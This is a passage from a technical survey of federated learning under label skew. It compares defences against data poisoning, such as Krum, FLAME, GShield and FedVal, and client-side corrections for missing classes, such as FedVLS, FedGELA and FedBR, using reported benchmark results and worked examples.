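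Jebreel and colleagues object that the server can have realistic validation data only if it knows how the clients' data are distributed, and federated learning is supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. The objection is weaker for hospitals that can agree on a shared test set than for a keyboard app with a billion users.

### A benchmark of 17 defences

Most papers test a new defence against only a few attacks and compare it with only a few other defences. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, FLPoison, to compare 17 defences under the same conditions. They tested each defence against 15 attacks on two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), with two levels of skew and two ways of training, for a total of 2,040 settings. Clients took one step per round in one way of training and several in the other. The skewed data had a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5.

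The next table gives averages over the seven attacks that the benchmark counts as data poisoning, on MNIST with single-step updates. FLAME, one of the defenses in the table, groups updates by direction, shortens the long ones and adds noise.

| Rule | Accuracy, IID | Accuracy, skewed | Attack success, IID | Attack success, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 95.2% | 94.7% | 77.7% | 62.5% |
| Krum | 94.5% | 75.7% | 11.7% | 39.0% |
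| Multi-Krum | 96.4% | 81.6% | 11.8% | 44.4% |
| Median | 95.4% | 74.9% | 21.1% | 39.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 94.8% | 93.2% | 74.7% | 58.4% |
| FoolsGold | 69.6% | 62.4% | 58.4% | 21.7% |
| FLTrust | 97.4% | 89.5% | 20.1% | 20.4% |
| FLAME | 97.0% | 88.5% | 11.8% | 30.3% |

On skewed data, Krum lost 19 percentage points of accuracy and the median lost 20, while plain averaging lost half a point. But plain averaging let 62.5% of the attacks succeed, compared with 39.0% for Krum and 20.4% for FLTrust. Most of these attacks are backdoors, which hardly affect accuracy on ordinary images, so accuracy alone makes plain averaging look like the best choice. Skew also more than tripled the success rate of attacks against Krum.

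On CIFAR-10, the way of training made a large difference. These results are all for skewed data:

| Rule | Accuracy, one step | Attack success, one step | Accuracy, several steps | Attack success, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 55.0% | 62.0% | 69.5% | 55.8% |
| Krum | 44.6% | 9.4% | 55.2% | 10.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 52.0% | 8.8% | 71.9% | 8.2% |
| Median | 69.5% | 54.0% | 74.3% | 59.2% |
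| FLTrust | 65.9% | 45.9% | 71.5% | 45.1% |

With several local steps, Multi-Krum was about as accurate as the mean and stopped most attacks. Krum stopped nearly as many but was 17 points less accurate. The two rules score clients in the same way, so most of that gap must come from Krum using one client's update instead of several. The median and FLTrust kept their accuracy but stopped only about half of the attacks.

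The mean doesn't always have the highest accuracy on MNIST either. With several local steps and skewed data, it reached 83.6%, compared with 86.7% for Krum. This is probably because five of the seven attacks also alter the update or the training procedure, for instance by magnifying the update, so they aren't pure data poisoning. Peng and colleagues' argument for the mean covers only wrong labels. Against the benchmark's model-poisoning attacks, with single-step updates on skewed MNIST data, the mean averaged 47.0% accuracy, compared with 88.3% for FLTrust.

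Zhang and colleagues conclude that there are almost no robust defences for non-IID data. Their results support this for the defences they tested, but are weaker evidence about missing classes, which are uncommon at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and could cause larger losses. The benchmark reports only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether Krum's 19 points came from a few classes or all ten. Some defences needed a lower learning rate on skewed data because strict filtering slowed their training, so the comparison is not entirely even.

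### Mixing updates before filtering

If robust rules fail because honest updates are too far apart, the server can use bucketing to bring them closer together. It shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies a robust rule to the group averages.

Suppose three of ten clients have only C, and the others have only A and B. The median of the ten updates to C's bias is negative, because seven clients push it down. Bucketing can help here. If the server averages the updates in random pairs before taking the median, the three clients with C land in three different pairs about two times in three. When the model's predicted probability for C is 1/3, those three pairs have positive averages, so the median of the five averages is also positive. If only one client has C, bucketing doesn't help, because at most one pair has a positive average and the median stays negative.

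With bucketing, however, a poisoned client also affects everyone in its group. Under Zhang and colleagues' condition, Krum tolerates up to eight poisoned clients among 20 without bucketing, but only three when it works on pairs. This may partly explain why bucketing did so badly in the benchmark. Averaged over all data-poisoning settings on MNIST, its accuracy was 48.4% and the attacks succeeded 81.2% of the time, both worse than with plain averaging.

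Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues used in the experiments described earlier, replaces each client's update with the average of itself and the updates closest to it. With $n$ clients, each average includes $n-f$ updates. If only one client has class C, its update is not among the closest to any other client's. With ten clients and $f=3$, that update therefore appears only in its own average, with a weight of 1/7. A plain mean of the ten averages would give it 1/70 of the total weight, compared with 1/10 without mixing. Mixing brings the updates closer together partly by removing what was unusual about them.

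*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* also finds that existing methods for handling skewed data work when few updates are corrupt but perform much worse when many are.

### Defences designed for skewed data

Two defences from 2025 try to allow for differences between honest clients. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) has the server measure how much honest clients normally differ during the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds, called safe rounds, when it assumes that every client is honest. The server compares the directions of the clients' last-layer gradients, sorts the clients into two clusters and keeps the larger, denser one. It then records that cluster's average similarity $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. In later rounds, it accepts a client with similarity $s$ only if $|s-\mu|/\sigma$ is below a threshold.

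The tests used 50 clients, half of which took part in each round, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Between 5% and 25% of the clients flipped labels after the safe rounds. The abstract reports an improvement of 43% to 65% for the targeted class. These are percentage points of recall in one setting, a network traffic dataset with five safe rounds and 5% poisoned clients. GShield's recall there was 79.5%, compared with 14.6% to 36.2% for Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME. On Fashion-MNIST under the same conditions, GShield reached 95.9% and the others 93.3% to 95.6%.

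GShield's advantage on Fashion-MNIST grew with the number of attackers. When 25% of clients were poisoned, its recall was 92.3%, compared with 80.5% to 88.8% for the other methods. Sameera and colleagues don't include plain averaging in these comparisons, so it is unclear how much harm the attack would have done without a defence.

GShield's safe rounds are a weakness when classes are missing. It discards the smaller cluster in these rounds too, even though it assumes that every client is still honest. Clients with an unusual mixture of classes can therefore be excluded before the first attack and fall outside the accepted range afterwards. The assumption also overlooks errors that are present from the start, which are common. If a hospital has mislabelled melanomas for years, its updates are wrong from the first round and may help set the range that the server accepts.

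The other defence, by Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, combines Krum's assumption with FoolsGold's. It gives each client the product of two scores:

$$s_p(k)=\frac{1}{\sum_{i=f}^{n-f-1}\delta_{k,i}},\qquad s_d(k)=\frac{\sigma_k}{\lVert\mu_k\rVert},$$

where $\delta_{k,i}$ is the squared distance from client $k$'s update to its $i$-th nearest neighbour. The first score is high for a client close to the others, but it ignores the $f-1$ nearest neighbours, who might be accomplices, and the $f$ furthest. The second uses the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the group formed by client $k$ and its $f-1$ nearest neighbours. It is low when that group is suspiciously uniform. The server removes the $f$ clients with the lowest products and weights the rest by theirs.

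The second score only partly offsets the penalty on an honest client with a rare class. If such a client is ten times as far from its neighbours as other clients are from theirs, its first score is 100 times lower. Its second score is about ten times higher, provided the group means have similar lengths. The product is still about ten times lower, so the server is likely to remove the client.

Ergisi and colleagues tested severe skew, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and ten clients of which three were malicious. They compared PRODIGY with five robust rules, all strengthened by nearest-neighbour mixing. With ten local steps per round, the final accuracies were:

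| Attack | Plain averaging | Five robust rules | PRODIGY |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 74.1% to 77.1% | 74.7% |
| Little is Enough | 14.5% | 10.3% to 23.7% | 66.1% |
| Label flipping | 58.8% | 56.0% to 61.8% | 62.7% |
| Reversed updates | 10.0% | 65.9% to 69.4% | 61.5% |

PRODIGY gains most against Little is Enough, an attack in which malicious clients coordinate their updates, because it is designed to detect that coordination. Against wrong labels, it was only slightly better than the other rules. When clients also used momentum, it scored 57.9% against wrong labels, behind four of the five other rules, which scored 61.4% to 69.1%. With momentum, plain averaging also did better than PRODIGY against reversed updates, scoring 64.0% compared with 46.7%.

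Ergisi and colleagues explained the difficulty with reversed updates by comparing distances between clients. In one round, a malicious client's update was closer to an honest client's update than another honest client's was. PRODIGY also works best when the server knows how many clients are malicious.

### Honest clients that lose their place

Few servers know how many clients are poisoned, and the number varies from round to round. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) argue in *FedVal* that a filter must therefore discard many more clients than there are attackers. Suppose four of 40 clients are poisoned and the server picks ten at random for each round. On average one of the ten is poisoned, but in about 4% of rounds three or more are. If the server discards three clients every round to protect against most of those cases, it removes at least two honest clients per round on average. In the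 much larger systems that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider, where at most 0.1% of clients are poisoned, almost every discarded client would be honest.

Among honest clients, a filter is most likely to discard those with unusual data. It may discard them in every round, in which case the model never learns the information found only in their data. *OmniMed-FL* (2026), a study of federated clinical diagnosis, also warns that robust rules may discard genuine information about minority classes, although it didn't test any attacks.

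To show the effect, Valadi and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among clients so that 70% of them lacked the same two classes and the rest had all ten. Accuracy on those two classes stayed near zero for most methods, including Multi-Krum, plain averaging and FedProx. Plain averaging and FedProx don't exclude any clients, so wrongful exclusion can't be the main cause. Each client made ten passes over its data per round, which gave the clients without the two classes many steps in which to lower those classes' scores.

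One filter, Fang and colleagues' loss-function-based rejection, did partly succeed. It tests every client's model on data at the server and removes the models with the highest loss. Here it probably removed some clients that lacked the two classes, which gave more weight to the clients that had them. Whether a filter harms a rare class therefore depends on what the filter measures.

The same paper also has evidence that robustness doesn't always reduce fairness, and that a robust rule can sometimes help the less common classes. FEMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters, divided by writer, with about four times as many examples of each digit as of each letter. Without attacks, most of the robust rules treated the classes more evenly than plain averaging did, though Multi-Krum and loss-based rejection had lower overall accuracy. The letters were scarce rather than missing, so this result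 doesn't contradict the five-client example.

### Scoring each class separately

A server could instead give more weight to clients that have rare classes. *FedRAW* (2026) does this by counting how many clients hold each label, using summaries that the clients send before training. It justifies collecting the summaries on the grounds that medical institutions often share such information. But if a clinic has mislabelled moles as a rare disease, its summary contains the same mistake, and the rule gives the clinic's errors extra weight.

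FedVal checks whether a client's model actually recognises the class. The server keeps a small validation set with equal numbers of each class and measures every client's loss on each class separately. Client $d$ then gets the score

$$S_d=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\max\Bigl(1,\Bigl(\frac{\bar L_k}{\bar L}\Bigr)^{s_2}\Bigr)\,\frac{s_1(\bar L_k-L_{k,d})}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}+Cs_1\right].$$

$L_{k,d}$ is the client's loss on class $k$, $\bar L_k$ is the average over all clients, $\bar L$ is the average over all classes, and $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ measures how widely the losses for the class vary. The fraction raises the score of a client that does better than average on a class, and the factor in front of it increases this effect for classes on which the clients as a group do badly. The last term gives every client a basic score. The server then averages the updates, weighted by score.

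Valadi and colleagues set $s_1$ and the parameter $C$ to 3. In each round, the server chooses $s_2$ again by trying five values, starting from 3. With $s_2=3$ and three classes, an average client scores 27. If the average loss on class C is twice the overall average, the factor for that class is 8. A client that is one MAD better than average on class C and one MAD worse on classes A and B then scores $27+24-3-3=45$. Without the factor, it would score 24 and get less weight than an average client. FedVal therefore gives most weight to the client that Krum and the median would have ignored.

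In the experiment with two classes missing at 70% of the clients, FedVal was the only method that properly learned both. On FEMNIST, it raised accuracy on lowercase letters from 32% with plain averaging to 53%. When 10% or 20% of the clients labelled horses as deer, the final model trained with FedVal made that mistake hardly more often than it did without an attack. The server needed about 7.5 validation images per class for this, and one per class was enough against an untargeted attack.

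This is the best evidence that a defence can protect both robustness and rare classes, but Valadi and colleagues tested the two separately, and none of their attacks took place while most clients lacked a class. In that situation, FedVal would lower the weight of both an honest client without C and a poisoned client that has labelled every C as B, because both would have a high loss on C. The method can give more weight to a client with correct examples of C, but it does not identify why the others do badly.

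FedVal also has to test each client's model, so it doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation. Like FLTrust, it can protect only the classes for which the server has examples. Ten images per class are easy to collect for horses and deer, but for a rare disease the server may have to get them from the same few hospitals whose labels it is supposed to check.

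## What can be corrected or checked at the client

Unlike the server, a client has the images, their labels and a count of each class. It can change its training so that the model loses less accuracy on a missing class, and it can look for wrong labels before it trains. The data stay on the client, but the server has to trust that the client took these steps.

### Weakening the push

The simplest correction weakens the push on a missing class's weights. Li and colleagues first published their restricted softmax in 2021 under the name FedRS. During local training, it multiplies each class score by a factor $\alpha_c$:

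$$\tilde p_{i,c}=\frac{\exp(\alpha_c\,w_c^\top h_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\alpha_j\,w_j^\top h_i)} .$$

The factor is 1 for classes the client has and a constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for missing ones. A local step then changes the weights of a missing class by

$$w_c\leftarrow w_c-\alpha\,\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde p_{i,c}\,h_i .$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary softmax, and at $\alpha=0$ the weights don't change. Li and colleagues recommend 0.9, which can have a larger effect than its closeness to 1 suggests because $\alpha$ also acts inside $\tilde p_{i,c}$. If an image gives the missing class a score of 10 and another class a much higher one, $\alpha=0.9$ cuts the push to about a third. Images that resemble the missing class produce such scores, and they normally cause most of the damage.

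When scores are close to zero, the same factor has little effect. In the earlier example with 100 samples of A and 200 of B, steps of size 0.3 and only the biases changing, C's probability still falls to about 16% after ten local steps and 2.5% after 100, compared with 15% and 2% under ordinary softmax. Even with $\alpha=0.1$, it would fall to about 6% after 100 steps, because the biases of A and B keep rising.

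Li and colleagues tested restricted softmax with 100 clients, each with a random number of classes from two up to all of them. Average accuracy over eight combinations of dataset and network was 64.0% with federated averaging and 66.6% with restricted softmax. SCAFFOLD, which corrects drift in general, also reached 66.6%. The gain from restricted softmax was as high as six percentage points on one network and below one point on CIFAR-100.

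### Preserving what the global model knew

A weaker push does not help maintain the model's knowledge of a class. Knowledge distillation can, because it trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, and each client can use its copy of the global model as the teacher. Early versions applied distillation to all classes, while Lee and colleagues' method, FedNTD, left out only the labelled class of each image.

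Guo, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning*, apply it only to the classes a client lacks, which they call vacant. Their method, FedVLS, minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{cal}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{dis}}+\mathcal L_{\text{logit}} .$$

The first is a calibrated cross-entropy like the one Legate and colleagues tested, which removes the push on vacant classes.

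The second loss is the distillation. Let $O$ be the set of vacant classes and $f_o(x)$ the score of class $o$ on image $x$. The client turns the scores of the vacant classes alone into probabilities,

$$q_o(x)=\frac{\exp f_o(x)}{\sum_{c\in O}\exp f_c(x)},$$

and does the same with the global model's scores to get $q^g_o(x)$. The loss is the average over the client's images of

$$\sum_{o\in O}q^g_o(x)\,\log\frac{q^g_o(x)}{q_o(x)} .$$

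The published formula has the fraction upside down, which would reward disagreement with the global model, but the text describes the version given here.

The gradient for the score of a vacant class is $\lambda(q_o-q^g_o)$. Suppose a client lacks C and D, and the global model splits the probability for an image 80 to 20 between them. If the client's model has drifted to 60 to 40, the correction raises C's score and lowers D's by the same amount. It therefore preserves the vacant classes' scores relative to one another, but not relative to A and B. When a client lacks only one class, both models assign that class a probability of 1 and the distillation loss is always zero, so the client with A and B but no C would not benefit.

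The third loss lowers the score of each class on images of other classes:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{logit}}=\sum_c p(c)\,\log\Bigl(\frac1N\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq c}\exp f_c(x_i)\Bigr).$$

Here $p(c)$ is the class's share of the client's data, so the push is strongest for common classes and zero for vacant ones. Guo and colleagues added it because local models tended to mistake scarce classes for common ones. It probably also helps vacant classes by keeping the scores of A and B from growing too high on images of C.

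The main tests used ten clients, all of which took part in every round. On CIFAR-10 they made ten passes over their data in each of 100 rounds. Guo and colleagues compared FedVLS with 12 other methods and report the highest accuracy that each global model reached in any round, averaged over three runs. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

| Data at each client | Federated averaging | FedLC | Restricted softmax | Best of nine others | FedVLS |
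|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, 0.5 | 91.5% | 92.0% | 92.6% | 92.5% | 92.7% |
| Dirichlet, 0.1 | 82.0% | 82.2% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| Dirichlet, 0.05 | 62.9% | 57.3% | 63.2% | 70.5% | 75.7% |
| Two single-class blocks | 44.6% | 55.1% | 42.2% | 68.5% | 68.0% |

Restricted softmax did almost as well as FedVLS with moderate skew, but no better than federated averaging when most classes were missing. Li and colleagues got more favourable results with clients that had, on average, about six in ten classes.

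FedVLS had the highest accuracy in 13 of the 15 ways of dividing four image datasets, though often by only a fraction of a point. Its lead over the best alternative at 0.05 also depended on the network, and was 5.2 points with the network in the table, 2.5 with ResNet18 and 0.8 with ResNet32. On news articles in four classes, also at 0.05, it reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the best alternative and 71.1% for federated averaging.

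Guo and colleagues also looked at single classes. They took one client with 1,471 dogs, 1,360 ships, 366 trucks and 141 cats, and measured its model's accuracy after local training:

| Model | Six vacant classes | Cats | Dogs, ships and trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model before local training | 79.8% | 72.1% | 86.0% |
| Federated averaging | 0% | 44.1% | 97.4% |
| Distillation on all classes | 1.9% | 51.9% | 95.9% |
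| FedNTD | 15.5% | 58.1% | 96.3% |
| FedVLS | 49.6% | 64.6% | 90.0% |

FedVLS kept far more accuracy on the vacant classes than the alternatives did, but lost some on the common ones. Its accuracy on the vacant classes still fell 30 points in a single round, so the server's averaging has to restore the rest. The table covers only one client, whose six vacant classes gave the distillation many classes to act on.

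Removing parts of the method shows how much each contributes. These accuracies are for a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05:

| Losses used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 75.7% | 65.7% | 45.2% |
| Without the third loss | 71.5% | 65.3% | 44.9% |
| Without distillation | 70.3% | 64.2% | 39.0% |
| Calibrated loss only | 57.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |

Distillation matters more than the third loss on every dataset, especially Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, however, the third loss alone recovers 13 of the 18 points that the two recover together, without using the global model's knowledge.

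### Fixing the weights

A client can't damage a missing class's weight vector if it never trains that vector. In FedGELA, by Fan and colleagues, the server starts by giving the classes fixed weight vectors of equal length, spaced so that the cosine between any two is $-1/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. The angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 for ten. Clients train only the earlier layers, which learn to move each image's features towards its class's fixed vector.

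Each client also multiplies the vector for class $c$ by $C\,n_{k,c}/n_k$, where $n_{k,c}$ is its number of examples of the class. For the client with 100 A and 200 B, the factors are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. Each client's loss includes only the classes it has, so this client's loss omits class C. The server's model uses the vectors without these factors.

Fan and colleagues tested this with exactly two classes per client. Ten clients took part in each round, and SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers:

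| Dataset and number of clients | Federated averaging | Best alternative | FedGELA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 47.3% | 52.0% | 59.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 36.2% | 44.7% | 54.8% |
| SVHN, 10 | 69.3% | 76.1% | 83.6% |
| SVHN, 50 | 66.9% | 73.0% | 77.2% |

The fixed vectors account for most of the improvement in the global model. On the six-client skin-image dataset, they raised its accuracy from 73.6% to 75.5%, and the client-specific factors added another 0.3 points. The factors mainly help the clients' own models. The fixed vectors alone lowered accuracy on the clients' own skin images from 77.3% to 69.9%, and adding the factors raised it to 79.3%. These are overall accuracies, so they don't show whether the model got better at recognizing actinic keratoses.

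Fixed vectors stay apart, but the earlier layers can still lose the differences between classes that a client lacks.

### Adding artificial images

Guo, Tang and Lin (2023), in *FedBR*, leave the push in place and add a pull against it. They create artificial images by averaging random sets of real ones and give each a label that is spread equally over all $C$ classes. The client adds the loss on these images, multiplied by $\lambda$, to its ordinary loss. The bias gradient for a missing class becomes

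$$\bar p_c+\lambda\Bigl(\bar p'_c-\frac1C\Bigr),$$

where $\bar p_c$ is the model's average probability for the class on real images and $\bar p'_c$ the average on artificial ones.

Training on the artificial images gives a missing class a balance point, which it normally lacks. For the client with 100 A and 200 B, if only the biases change and $\lambda=1$, C's probability settles at about 17% instead of falling towards zero. But the artificial images pull C's weights towards a blurred mix of other classes, so they can keep C's score up without teaching the model what C looks like.

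A second part of FedBR keeps the client's features for the artificial images close to the global model's and distinct from its features for real images. With ten clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, the complete method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.0% to 64.7%. Using only the artificial images with equal labels gave 64.3%. With 100 clients, ten of them per round, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 41.6%.

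The local models hardly improved. On a test set with all classes, they averaged 21.8% accuracy, compared with 21.0% under federated averaging, while the global model improved from 46.4% to 47.7%. (The table's caption gives the dataset as CIFAR-10, but the figures match the CIFAR-100 runs.) In the same test, an older method that shares labelled artificial images raised local accuracy to 32.8%, but its global model reached only 46.8%. Improving each client's model across all classes therefore doesn't necessarily produce a better global model.

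Averages of clients' images can reveal private details. FedBR can instead average images from an unrelated public dataset and let each client mix the result with its own images. This worked at least as well as using averages of clients' images, but training took about twice as much computation as federated averaging.

### Checking which classes are present

Restricted softmax, FedVLS and FedGELA all need the client to know which classes it lacks. It can find out by counting its labels for each class in a list that all clients have agreed on. The count can stay on the device, so this check reveals nothing to the server.

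The clients also need a rule for classes with very few examples. In a test with 3,550 people's handwriting, Li and colleagues treated a character as missing if a client had fewer than two examples of it. The average client had more than two examples for only 25 of the 62 characters.

A client can also have a count of zero for a class because its images of that class are under another label, or because nobody looked for the class. The second can happen at a hospital that labels only the diseases in its own field. The label list should therefore distinguish "absent" from "not assessed", so that the training program can leave unassessed diseases out of the loss.

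Where possible, the best response to a missing class is to collect examples of it. They pull the class's weights towards its real features, which no change to the loss can do. A server with public data can also make up for classes missing from the clients' updates. In *Robust Federated Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Networks with Unreliable Connections* (2025), the server looks for classes that are missing from the models it received in a round, for instance because a connection failed. It trains an additional model on its own examples of those classes and includes it in the average. This helps little with a rare disease that has no public images.

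### Checking the labels

A client can also search its own data for wrong labels. Ovi and Gangopadhyay (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, call their version confident federated learning. The client proceeds as follows:

1. It divides its data into, say, five parts and trains five models, each on four of the parts. Each model then predicts the labels of the part it has not seen.
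2. For each class $j$, it computes a threshold $t_j$, which is the average probability of $j$ on the examples labelled $j$:

$$t_j=\frac1{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p_j(x).$$

3. For each example, it finds the classes whose probability reaches their threshold and picks the most probable of them. If that class differs from the label, the client leaves the example out of training.

If images labelled "melanoma" have an average melanoma probability of 70%, an image labelled "mole" with a melanoma probability of 80% looks mislabelled.

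Ovi and Gangopadhyay tested the check by flipping some labels at a few clients. It detected over 88% of the flipped labels on MNIST and 86% on Fashion-MNIST, with about 5% false positives. On two sets of sound recordings, with 10% to 35% of the labels flipped, it detected 93% and 90% on average. They don't report how well a global model trained on the cleaned data recognised the affected classes.

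False positives matter more when errors are rare. Suppose 40 of a clinic's 4,000 labels are wrong, and the check flags 88% of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones. It would flag about 35 wrong labels and 198 correct ones. Automatically deleting all the flagged examples could remove some of the few examples in a scarce class, so a doctor should review the flagged examples first.

Ovi and Gangopadhyay put the method's limit at about 35% wrong labels, but it can fail well below that if the errors are consistent. The poisoned client with 100 examples each of A, B and C has all its Cs labelled B, so a third of its labels are wrong. None of its five models is trained on any example labelled C, so they give C almost no probability. C has no threshold either, so the check would find nothing. The client could use the global model's predictions instead, but only if the global model still recognises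 C.

For clients that the local check can't clean, Ovi and Gangopadhyay propose a second method. Each client sends the server a shortened feature vector and the label for every training example. The server then checks whether each class lies in the same region of feature space at all clients. When one client had swapped the labels of zeros and ones, those two classes appeared in each other's regions.

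This might distinguish a missing class from a mislabelled one. An honest client without C would have no group for C, and its images of B would lie where other clients' images of B do, whereas the poisoned client's "B" group would also contain images of C. Ovi and Gangopadhyay did not test this. The method also gives the server every client's exact class counts, which many clients would want to keep private. An attacker who controls the device could also send false features.

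### Where correction and protection part

Corrections for missing classes can accidentally weaken label flipping. Suppose the global model gives an image of C the probabilities 5% for A, 5% for B and 90% for C, and the poisoned client labels it B. With ordinary softmax, the factors in the last layer's gradient are 0.05 for A, −0.95 for B and 0.90 for C. The client has no examples labelled C, so the calibrated loss in FedVLS drops that class, and the factors become 0.33, −0.33 and 0. The client then doesn't change C's weights in that layer, and it moves B's weights towards the image only about a third as fast.

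However, distillation preserves the global model's errors as well as its knowledge. If poisoned clients have trained the global model to confuse C with D, honest clients that lack both classes will train their own models to keep the confusion, and they have no images that could show the mistake.

Corrections that give more weight to confident clients carry a greater risk. In FedCC, where clients share predictions and can answer "unknown", Ye and colleagues weight each client's prediction for an image by one minus its probability of "unknown". The server then removes the "unknown" part and rescales the rest. Suppose nine clients lack the class in an image and each gives "unknown" a probability of 90%, while a tenth gives it 0%. The tenth client then supplies about 92% of the final prediction. This is the right result if only the tenth client has the class, but a poisoned client that reports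 0% gets the same influence.

Similarly, an attacker who controls the client's software can skip a label check. Ovi and Gangopadhyay suggest that clients send the server a score for the quality of their labels, but the same attacker can invent the score. The check can still catch a careless clerk's scattered errors, and someone who can only corrupt the data can't switch it off.

Hardware that certifies which program a device ran could in principle show that the check took place, but like the cryptographic proofs of correct training, it would not show whether the labels are right. To check the labels, hospitals could agree to let an outside expert re-examine a random sample. If one in 20 of the cases a clinic labels "mole" is really a melanoma, a sample of 59 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one melanoma. Such reviews are practical for five hospitals but not for a million phones,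 and experts can disagree about the diagnosis.

The main experiments on restricted softmax, FedVLS, FedGELA and FedBR use only honest clients. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* tests a correction for skew under attack, and its claim that using a loss function in this way is new suggests that few such experiments exist. The server sets target class proportions for all clients, and each client reweights its examples to match them, so that malicious updates are easier to tell from honest ones. The paper reports much better results than existing defences on skewed data, against attackers that see every client's update.

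The server can base the target on class proportions that the clients report. Attackers can lie about theirs, although the paper finds that this has a limited effect. Missing classes are a more basic problem. If the target is one third for each class, the client with 100 examples of A and 200 of B gives each A example a weight of 1 and each B example a weight of 0.5. In a new model, this reduces the client's gradient for C's bias only from 1/3 to 2/9, so its update still lowers that bias.

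Methods for handling wrong labels can also fail when classes are missing. In *One Round Is All You Need*, every hospital lacked labels for some diseases, and one algorithm designed for noisy labels wrongly classified most of the hospitals as noisy. Another, FedLSR, had a balanced accuracy of 64.6% with one class missing, but with seven missing its accuracy was 50.0%, no better than chance.
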